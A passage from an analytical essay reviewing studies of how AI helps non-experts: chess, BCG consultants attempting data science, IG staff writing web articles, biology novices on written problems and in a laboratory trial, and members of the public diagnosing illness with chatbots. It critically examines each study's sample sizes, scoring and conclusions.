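Edwards describes a game that shows what the human used to contribute. A published guide to the opening recommended castling, and engines of the time preferred it because it would leave White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and hold the draw. He moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, although the win was too far ahead for the engines to find. ZackS had relied on the same weakness in engines in 2005. Newer engines that evaluate positions with neural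 networks mostly lack this weakness, and Edwards found serious errors in almost all of his old games when he checked them with these engines.

Edwards thinks the human's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are fixed. In his championship final, he tried to force the Russian player Sergey Osipov to advance one pawn step by step until White could break through on the other side of the board. By his count, forcing the pawn to the first square he wanted took 37 moves. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

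## Employees doing another profession's work

Few jobs have a standard measure of skill like a chess rating, but two companies have let researchers compare employees from other fields, working with AI, against professionals at office work. At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, general consultants attempted the work of data scientists. At IG, a British trading firm, marketing staff and technologists wrote articles for the company's website, which its web analysts normally write.

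### Consultants attempting data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, report a randomised controlled trial with BCG consultants, most of whom said they had no coding experience. Half of them got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and about 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other half worked without ChatGPT and got equally long training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The trial therefore measured uplift in the strict sense. As an expert benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same work without AI.

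An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the tasks and results. The trial took place in March and April 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, chosen at random, and had up to 90 minutes for each.

In the coding task, consultants had to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two data files and picked out the five customers with the highest average cost. The researchers specified the cleaning steps in detail because they wanted to test whether people could write working code, not whether they knew how an analyst should handle messy data.

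The statistics task was a set of questions in which consultants had to find the faults in a plan from ChatGPT for predicting which home buyers would take out a mortgage, interpret graphs of a model's errors, and work out some probabilities. The prediction task was the most open-ended. Consultants received the results of past international football matches and had to build a model that rated how predictable each match was, choosing both the method and the definition of "predictable" themselves.

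The paper's sample sizes look inconsistent because they count people at different stages. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants, of whom 573 began the trial and 487 handed in work for both of their tasks. About 300 people did any given task, since nobody did all three. (One table puts the starting total at 983, but its two groups of 493 add up to 986.)

Losing half the sample could have biased the comparison if weaker consultants were more likely to give up in one group than in the other. Of those who began, 87 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 83 per cent of the other group finished both tasks. Wiles and colleagues recalculated the gains under the most and least favourable assumptions about the extra finishers in the ChatGPT group. The gain on coding stayed between 47 and 56 percentage points, so dropouts don't explain the result.

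The table shows how far each group fell short of the data scientists' average, in percentage points.

| Task | Shortfall without ChatGPT | Shortfall with ChatGPT | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 | 62% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 | 40% |

These are large gains over people who could use the internet but not ChatGPT. The consultants with ChatGPT were also about nine minutes faster on coding and 14 minutes faster on prediction, but no faster on statistics.

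The consultants still fell short of the data scientists on average. On statistics and prediction, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The coding result is less certain. The consultants were 14 points behind, with a margin of error running from about 30 points behind to two points ahead. In the earlier version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues took this to mean that the consultants had matched the data scientists on coding. That interpretation was too generous, because the result is also consistent with a 30-point gap. In the newer version, they reject the hypothesis that the consultants performed as well as expert data scientists.

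The coding score also gives credit for incomplete work. The researchers had planned to count only fully correct answers, but just five of the 167 consultants who did the task with ChatGPT found the right five customers, and nobody without it did. So they instead counted how many of ten necessary steps each person got right, weighted by difficulty. This is a sensible way to detect progress, but a program that completes only most of the steps is of little use to a client who wants a list of customers.

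The prediction score has a different weakness. There is no single right answer to how predictable a football match was, so the researchers measured how far each consultant's ratings were from the closest data scientist's ratings. On this measure, a data scientist's own answer would get a perfect score even if it was bad, and a consultant who found a better method than any of the data scientists would lose marks. The 26-point shortfall shows that the consultants' answers differed from the data scientists' answers, which probably means they were worse.

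### Consultants who could already code

About three in ten of the consultants said at the start that they knew how to code. With ChatGPT, they came within five points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics, which Wiles and colleagues count as a match. They remained 20 points behind on prediction.

For practical purposes, a gap of five points is close to a match, though the consultants were grouped by their own descriptions of their skill. Much of this result was due to ChatGPT. Consultants who could code but had to work without ChatGPT finished 56 points behind the data scientists on the coding task, so their existing skill alone did not bring them close to a professional's level in 90 minutes.

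On the statistics task, ChatGPT helped the least experienced consultants most. Those who had never coded gained 31 points, compared with 16 for those who could code. On the prediction task, those who could code gained 27 points, while those who had never coded gained nine, which could easily be chance. The samples are too small to be sure that the two prediction gains really differ. If they do, the consultants who had never coded got less help than those who could code on the task where they had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like.

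The consultants who matched the data scientists were outsiders to the profession, but they had expertise close to the task, as did Maya the restaurant accountant and Stephen the amateur chess player.

### What the BCG trial did not compare

The trial establishes augmentation but leaves synergy open, because it had no AI-alone group whose work could be scored step by step. Data scientists at BCG and staff at OpenAI designed the tasks together so that GPT-4 would be a useful guide but would get the answers wrong if it worked alone. That design doesn't guarantee synergy, because only GPT-4's final answer had to be wrong, and 97 per cent of the consultants who used it on the coding task also got the final answer wrong. A wrong final answer could still have earned most of the marks for the ten steps.

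The rules also limited how much ChatGPT could help. *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues reprints the instructions for the statistics task, in which the researchers asked consultants not to paste in the exact question or send ChatGPT any images. Consultants therefore had to put each question into their own words and describe each graph, which takes some understanding of both. Few offices would impose these rules. Without them, the consultants might well have scored higher, but ChatGPT would have accounted for more of their score.

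The trial also did not include data scientists using ChatGPT, who would have been better able than the consultants to notice when its code did the wrong thing.

There are smaller doubts about the marking and the researchers' independence. GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model the consultants used, marked the answers that were not simply right or wrong. A data scientist validated its marking, but the model may still have favoured ChatGPT's phrasing. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles, of Boston University, was a paid consultant to BCG during the trial. Both companies stood to benefit if the trial showed a large gain. However, the team registered its plans in advance and published several findings that are awkward for anyone selling ChatGPT to businesses, including that the consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the rest in a short test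 afterwards without it.

### Overconfidence about ChatGPT

Another awkward finding concerns how well the consultants judged GPT-4's abilities. Before and after the tasks, they estimated how likely it was to answer particular questions correctly. Both groups started out about equally confident. GPT-4 could usually answer three of the seven questions in the final survey. It almost never managed the other four, which were to choose the best move in noughts and crosses, draw the word "hello" with keyboard symbols, split a bill between people who had ordered different things, and say which cities in a list had even-numbered populations.

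Consultants who had not used ChatGPT in the trial put its chances on those four questions at 65 to 75 per cent, already far too high. Those who had just spent up to three hours using it gave estimates five to ten points higher. On two of the three questions that GPT-4 could answer, the groups were about equally confident. Practice made people trust it more but did not make them better at judging which questions it could answer.

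The consultants' mistake is easy to understand. They had just watched ChatGPT write Python, and a person who can write a working Python program can certainly play noughts and crosses. People learn over a lifetime which human abilities go together, so they misjudge a system whose abilities are combined differently.

It is less clear that overconfidence damaged anyone's work. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants gained a lot from GPT-4 whether or not they had overrated it at the start. The overconfident gained about nine points less on the statistics task, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the differences on the other tasks could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4's help was useful at most steps of these tasks. Over-reliance would do more harm on tasks where its help was often bad.

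### Marketers and technologists writing web articles

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG that, unlike BCG's, included experts who had AI. It compared people from three occupations on work that belongs to one of them. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the participants were 12 web analysts, who write investment articles for IG's website as part of their job; 26 marketing specialists, who do related work but don't normally write such articles; and 40 technology specialists, mainly software developers and data scientists.

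Everyone planned an article's structure, keywords and main points, then wrote the article. The researchers randomly gave some people in each occupation an AI tool built for IG, while the rest worked without AI. IG executives marked the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average marks.

| Occupation | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
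|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI closed the gap in planning. Both groups of outsiders gained more than a full mark, finishing ahead of analysts working without AI and level with analysts who had the same tool. In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) call the outsiders' plans with AI "statistically indistinguishable" from the experts'. Candelon also worked on the BCG trial, and Bojinov is one of the researchers behind the IG experiment.

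Writing was different. The marketing specialists with AI came within 0.04 of the analysts with AI. Harvard Business Review treats this as falling short of the experts, but four hundredths of a mark is no difference worth mentioning, and Candelon and Bojinov describe the two groups' articles as comparable in quality. The technology specialists ended up half a mark lower. Those who wrote without AI had averaged 3.38, so the tool improved the quality of their articles by almost nothing. (Harvard Business Review prints the technologists' two writing marks in the opposite order, but Rand confirms that 3.42 was the mark with AI.)

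Rand reports that across all participants, AI cut planning time from about 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote articles of the same quality in a quarter of the time. An employer might value the time saved, but it doesn't amount to expert performance.

### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between outsiders and the people who normally do the work. They say this point depends on the type of task and on knowledge distance, which is how far a person's training is from the work attempted. Rand compares knowledge distance to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can learn another more easily than a stringed instrument.

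Both groups of outsiders received a reasonable draft from the tool and then had to decide what to do with it. The researchers' proposed explanation is that marketing specialists knew what such an article was for and how to hold a customer's attention and lead a reader towards opening an account, so they could compare the draft with that purpose, keep what served it and repair what didn't. Olga Pirog, who was IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers already knew what good content looked like and lacked only the experience of writing it.

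The technologists instead compared the draft with the technical documentation they were used to. Candelon and Bojinov report from the interviews that the technologists cut phrases that looked to them like marketing spin, shortened articles below the length that does well in search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist removed large parts of a draft because he preferred articles to be clear and direct. Another admitted he had not fully understood what the tool was doing and had "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

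On this account, distance mattered less for planning because a plan follows a template. The tool suggests headings and keywords, and even a newcomer can see whether they suit the topic. Writing, however, involves many small decisions about tone and emphasis that nobody can set out in full beforehand.

This explanation is plausible, and the BCG results fit it, since the consultants who came closest to the data scientists were the ones who could already code. But the IG scores don't fit it neatly. Without AI, marketing specialists planned articles no better than technologists did (3.04 against 3.02), though training closer to the analysts' work should have given them a head start. Apparently their training was close to the writing but no closer to the planning than a programmer's. So the distance between two occupations depends on the task. The planning results are also little evidence of whether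 AI can make up for distance, because the marketers and technologists started at about the same level on that task.

### Other explanations for the wall

The IG experiment's obvious weakness is its small size. Suppose that half of each group had AI, that each person wrote one article, and that marks had a standard deviation of 0.7. The comparison between six analysts and 13 marketing specialists would have a margin of error of about 0.7 marks in either direction, which is larger than the half-mark gap that makes up the wall. An experiment of this size can easily miss a real difference between the two groups, so finding them "indistinguishable" is only weak evidence that they performed equally well. The comparison between technologists and marketers includes more people, so it is more reliable. Charter, a publication about the workplace, reports that the technologists were significantly behind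 the marketers in writing, but also warns that the sample was very small and the tasks specific to marketing.

The researchers could randomly assign the tool but not people's occupations. IG's developers may be weaker writers than its marketers in general, or may have cared less about an article on investing. Either would lower their scores even if knowledge distance had no effect. But with AI, the developers scored about as well as everyone else on planning, which suggests they made some effort.

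The accounts also differ on how the technologists went wrong. Bojinov told Charter that people working outside their field "are just performing at the baseline of the model", because they might catch a blatant error but can't otherwise improve its output. Harvard Business Review likewise reports that many technologists copied and pasted the tool's suggestions. But according to the interviews, others edited the drafts and made them worse, which would put their work below the model's baseline.

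It matters a good deal which of these was more common. The experiment can't show this, but an AI-alone condition, in which executives marked the tool's unedited drafts, would have helped. If those drafts had scored about 3.4, the technologists added nothing, and the marketers' knowledge of marketing improved the article by half a mark. If the drafts had scored about 3.9, the marketers added nothing, and the technologists' edits lowered the score by half a mark. In that second case, IG could remove most of the wall by telling technologists to leave the draft alone.

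The editing habits also raise doubt about how deep the missing knowledge was. Candelon and Bojinov describe it as tacit, the kind that comes only with experience, but a short note might have prevented many of the mistakes they list. It could have asked people to keep the invitations to act, not to cut the length, and not to worry if the text sounded like marketing. The researchers at BCG gave their consultants much fuller guidance than that for the coding task, where the consultants gained most. If a short style guide closed the gap at IG, the gap would have come mostly from house rules that nobody had explained to the developers.

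The results may also depend on the tool, which was built for IG. If it produced good outlines in the company's format but only ordinary prose, it would help everyone more with planning than with writing, regardless of what they knew. The marketers' good marks for writing make this less likely to be the full explanation, unless those marks were mostly due to their own work.

### Planning, execution and checking

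Candelon and Bojinov conclude from IG that, in general, AI helps outsiders reach an expert's standard far more in planning than in execution. They advise companies to let mixed teams plan with AI and leave execution to people who know the field.

The BCG trial doesn't support such a general rule. ChatGPT closed the largest share of the gap on writing a Python program, which is execution by any ordinary definition. It closed the smallest share on the prediction task, which required much more planning because the consultants had to choose their own approach.

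How easily a person can check the result seems to fit both experiments better. A program that contains a mistake often stops with an error message, which the user can paste back into ChatGPT. The BCG consultants also had written guidelines to compare their output with, and IG had a template for outlines. No error message appears when someone deletes the line of an article that was supposed to bring in customers, or when a football model uses a poor definition of predictability. In those cases the person can check the result only against what they already know. Even with code the check is partial, because a program can run without errors and still list the wrong customers, as most of the consultants' programs presumably did.

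Neither experiment was designed to test this, and it is easy to find a pattern across five tasks after seeing the results. But the pattern is consistent with the evidence from the Kenyan entrepreneurs, who did badly when they had to judge open-ended advice.

Both experiments also used AI systems from 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves, and advise companies to keep checking where it is. The BCG tasks would probably no longer test a person and AI working together. The designers chose them because GPT-4 could not do them alone, but a current model could probably clean two data files and list five customers given only the request.

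The effect at IG is harder to guess. Better drafts would raise the marks of every technologist who copied and pasted. They would do less for the data scientist who prefers clear, direct articles, because he could cut the marketing from a good draft as easily as from a mediocre one.

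## Novices on biology problems and at the laboratory bench

The employees at BCG and IG worked entirely on a screen, where AI could produce most of the finished product. In a biology laboratory, AI can only advise, and a person has to do each step by hand. Two studies from February 2026 tested biology novices, one on written problems and the other in a laboratory. On the written problems, novices with AI got several times as many answers right as novices with only the internet, and they outscored experts on some sets of questions. In the laboratory, novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without it.

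Both studies measured uplift, meaning how much better novices did with AI than with the internet alone. AI developers care about uplift in biology because their models might help untrained people make biological weapons. They used to rely on benchmarks, sets of questions that a model answers by itself, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to be much help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out the danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. But a model's high score doesn't show that a novice can get the same answers from it and act on them.

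### Written problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of two groups of novices working on written problems. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The smaller group had ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film. Over two months they answered questions from six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The larger group had 47 people with a scientific or technical background who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task.

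Participants with AI could choose among several leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have been better than most novices at getting useful answers from them.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices without AI were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives novices with AI about an 18 per cent chance of being right. That is about three and a half times the rate without AI, but they were still wrong more than four times in five.

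The questions were hard to answer correctly by guessing. On several benchmarks, each question listed four to ten statements, and people had to select all the true ones and no others. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers.

AI raised scores on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant paper for that problem, and they suspect this is why AI made no difference. If they are right, much of AI's value on the other benchmarks may have come from finding the right information.

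The models often did better alone than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and AI alone scored 49 per cent. The clearest sign of synergy was on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent. But there were only 18 questions, and five right answers would produce the novices' score. A few participants had also found some of the benchmark's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

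About 83 per cent of the participants with AI tried to verify what it told them, but they were poor at judging whether they had the right answer. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for equally confident novices without AI.

### The experts' time limit

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in the laboratory, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3 per cent and the experts 31.0. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3.

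The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. On these three tests, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question.

Extra time alone doesn't turn a novice into an expert. Novices without AI had the same hour and a half as those with AI, yet they scored only 5 per cent on the virology test, and their answers hardly improved as they worked. But the novices with AI improved over time on the pathogen test, so some of their lead there may be due to the longer limit. Experts might also have improved with another hour, since they could have looked up details they couldn't remember. The novices had to submit their best guess every 30 minutes, so a fairer comparison would use their answers at the half-hour mark.

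The novices' leads are also small for a study of this size. Their score on the pathogen test appears to be based on about 80 answers from ten people. That gives a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction, slightly more than their lead over the experts. On the virology test, they led by five and a half points, with a margin of error of about eight.

A cautious reading is that novices with AI and an hour and a half did about as well as experts with half an hour and no AI. Whether the difference in time matters depends on the purpose. An employer paying by the hour would care that the experts were faster. Someone assessing the risk of misuse would care less, because a person with bad intentions can spend days on a problem. The study does not show how experts perform with AI.

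### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

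Participants worked independently in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions on how to meet them. The staff who assessed their results didn't know which group each participant was in. The researchers blocked AI on the internet group's devices and network. Four people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

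Of the five tasks, the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table shows the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the combined result in the last row.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
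|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main result before the trial began. Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group, so one more success with AI would have made the groups equal. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

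The trial had so little power because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped modestly, but the data don't rule out a small harm.

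Differences between the novices may have mattered more than AI did. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about 2 per cent of the internet group would have managed both. In fact, 6.6 per cent managed all three core tasks, so evidently the same few people tended to succeed at each one. People in the internet group who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

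The trial measured only uplift. No trained biologists did the tasks under the same conditions, so the trial has no expert benchmark, and an AI-alone condition was impossible because a chatbot can't handle lab equipment. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and everything in it, which a novice elsewhere would have to obtain.

### Why AI helped less at the bench

Low statistical power doesn't easily explain the whole difference between the two studies. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable to the odds ratio of 4.16 for written problems. Converted to a ratio of probabilities, that odds ratio becomes about 3.5, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

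One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A biologist, for example, can often see at a glance whether cells are healthy. Text chatbots are poorly suited to teaching this. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Models could have commented on photographs of the work, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image.

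Yet the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. AI didn't raise the success rate for cloning, even though cloning involves a lot of planning at a computer, which should suit a language model.

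Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for the reason in the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to work out which of the supplied items to use and how to combine them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right items. Only 12 of the 77 completed the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the manual work.

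According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong items, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded make up 41 per cent of those 29, but 21 per cent of the 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and concluded that a lack of manual skill was not the only barrier.

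This is good evidence that many failures began at the computer. But the 41 per cent figure needs care, because people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands, and the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. The internet group completed the task about as often as the AI group, so the analysis doesn't show that the models' mistakes left people worse off than a search engine would have.

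A trained biologist would probably have noticed many of these mistakes before starting, just as Maya noticed that her code had returned figures for the wrong period. The novices often discovered them only when an experiment failed, and even then they couldn't easily tell whether the plan was wrong or they had carried it out badly.

Errors of this kind also help explain why AI got people started more than it helped them finish. Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks (all except the warm-up in measuring liquids) into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the final one in cloning. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were right about as often as the internet group's. A chatbot can help a beginner start by providing a plausible plan within minutes, but the beginner has to get every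 important detail right to finish. Using the chatbot more didn't seem to solve the problem, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Between the second week and the last of the eight-week study, participants in the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Researchers still disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can put much of this supposedly unspoken knowledge into words, and that safety assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes a similar case, and notes that people use the term for almost any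 laboratory know-how. The cell culture results partly support this argument. But AI seems less useful for practical work, even to people who have the know-how. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

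### Newer models and repeat trials

The models in both studies are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found in the transcripts, and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable for cloning, where so many people failed because of a bad plan, but there is less reason to expect it for the manual steps. The prediction also comes from testing models on the old problems, so nobody can be sure how much better novices would do until they try.

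Benchmarks are also becoming more like practical work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. These tasks may predict a model's usefulness in a laboratory better than written questions do, but they still test the model working alone.

Specialists can't reliably predict how well novices will do at the bench. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the Active Site trial. Their median forecasts for the core tasks were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8 and 16. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner,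 but there were so few of them that the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the laboratory trial, recommends running such trials about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR also warns that trials may underestimate what AI makes possible, because many participants are slow to learn to use it and other companies may later build tools that make it easier to use.

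After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. A trial as large as the first one could detect a rise from 5 to 20 per cent, but it would probably miss a rise from 5 to 7 per cent. To detect the smaller rise reliably, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group.

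## Members of the public diagnosing illness with a chatbot

The biology novices had hours or weeks for their tasks, but someone with a terrible headache wants an answer in minutes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll from the same year in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past twelve months. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

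In a trial led by the University of Oxford, members of the public who used chatbots identified a relevant illness less often than those who looked things up in their usual way. The same chatbots almost always identified one when given the full case.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a medical scenario and imagined being the patient, such as a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action. The scenarios included more detail than needed, so participants had to work out what mattered.

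Participants then chose one of five courses of action: looking after themselves, booking a routine GP appointment, getting urgent primary care, going to a hospital emergency department or calling an ambulance. They also named every condition they thought relevant. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed plausible conditions for each scenario. Participants' answers counted as correct if they included at least one listed condition, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses.

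The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's, so the trial measured uplift over people's usual methods. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group, and also tested each model alone by giving it the full text of the scenarios.

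### How the right diagnosis got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

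According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 47 per cent of the control group's answers named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues calculate that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.45 to 2.13. People therefore did worse on this question with the chatbots than with ordinary resources.

The models scored 18 to 32 percentage points lower when they talked to a user instead of reading the full scenario. To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mainly asked closed questions,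 such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which did little to prompt the model to bring up anything else.

The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints exchanges between GPT-4o and two users who were given the scenario about bleeding on the brain. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o suggested to the first user that it might be a migraine or a tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. It told the second to go to the emergency room.

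Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistency. That is partly unfair, because a sudden onset is an important warning sign and might change a doctor's advice too. But a doctor would have asked the first user how the headache started, which GPT-4o did not do. A severe headache with a stiff neck is also worrying however it starts.

The models also made mistakes that were not caused by missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused too much on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem was.

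The larger loss, of more than 30 points for every model, came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were right. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of these were right. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been nearly as accurate, so users evidently had little idea which ones to keep.

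The scoring makes this loss look somewhat worse than it was. Wrong answers were not penalised, so a participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored around 65 to 73 per cent, about twice what users achieved, without knowing which condition was right.

Users may choose badly because they have trouble judging the quality of chatbots' answers. In a smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians found clear differences in quality between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten mostly young raters don't represent the general public, but the result is consistent with the Oxford findings. When two users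 in the Oxford study explained their choices, part of their reasoning treated the chatbot like a person. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some users did better. One noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion. Another held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

### Choosing what to do

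What a sick person does next usually matters more than whether they can name the illness, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

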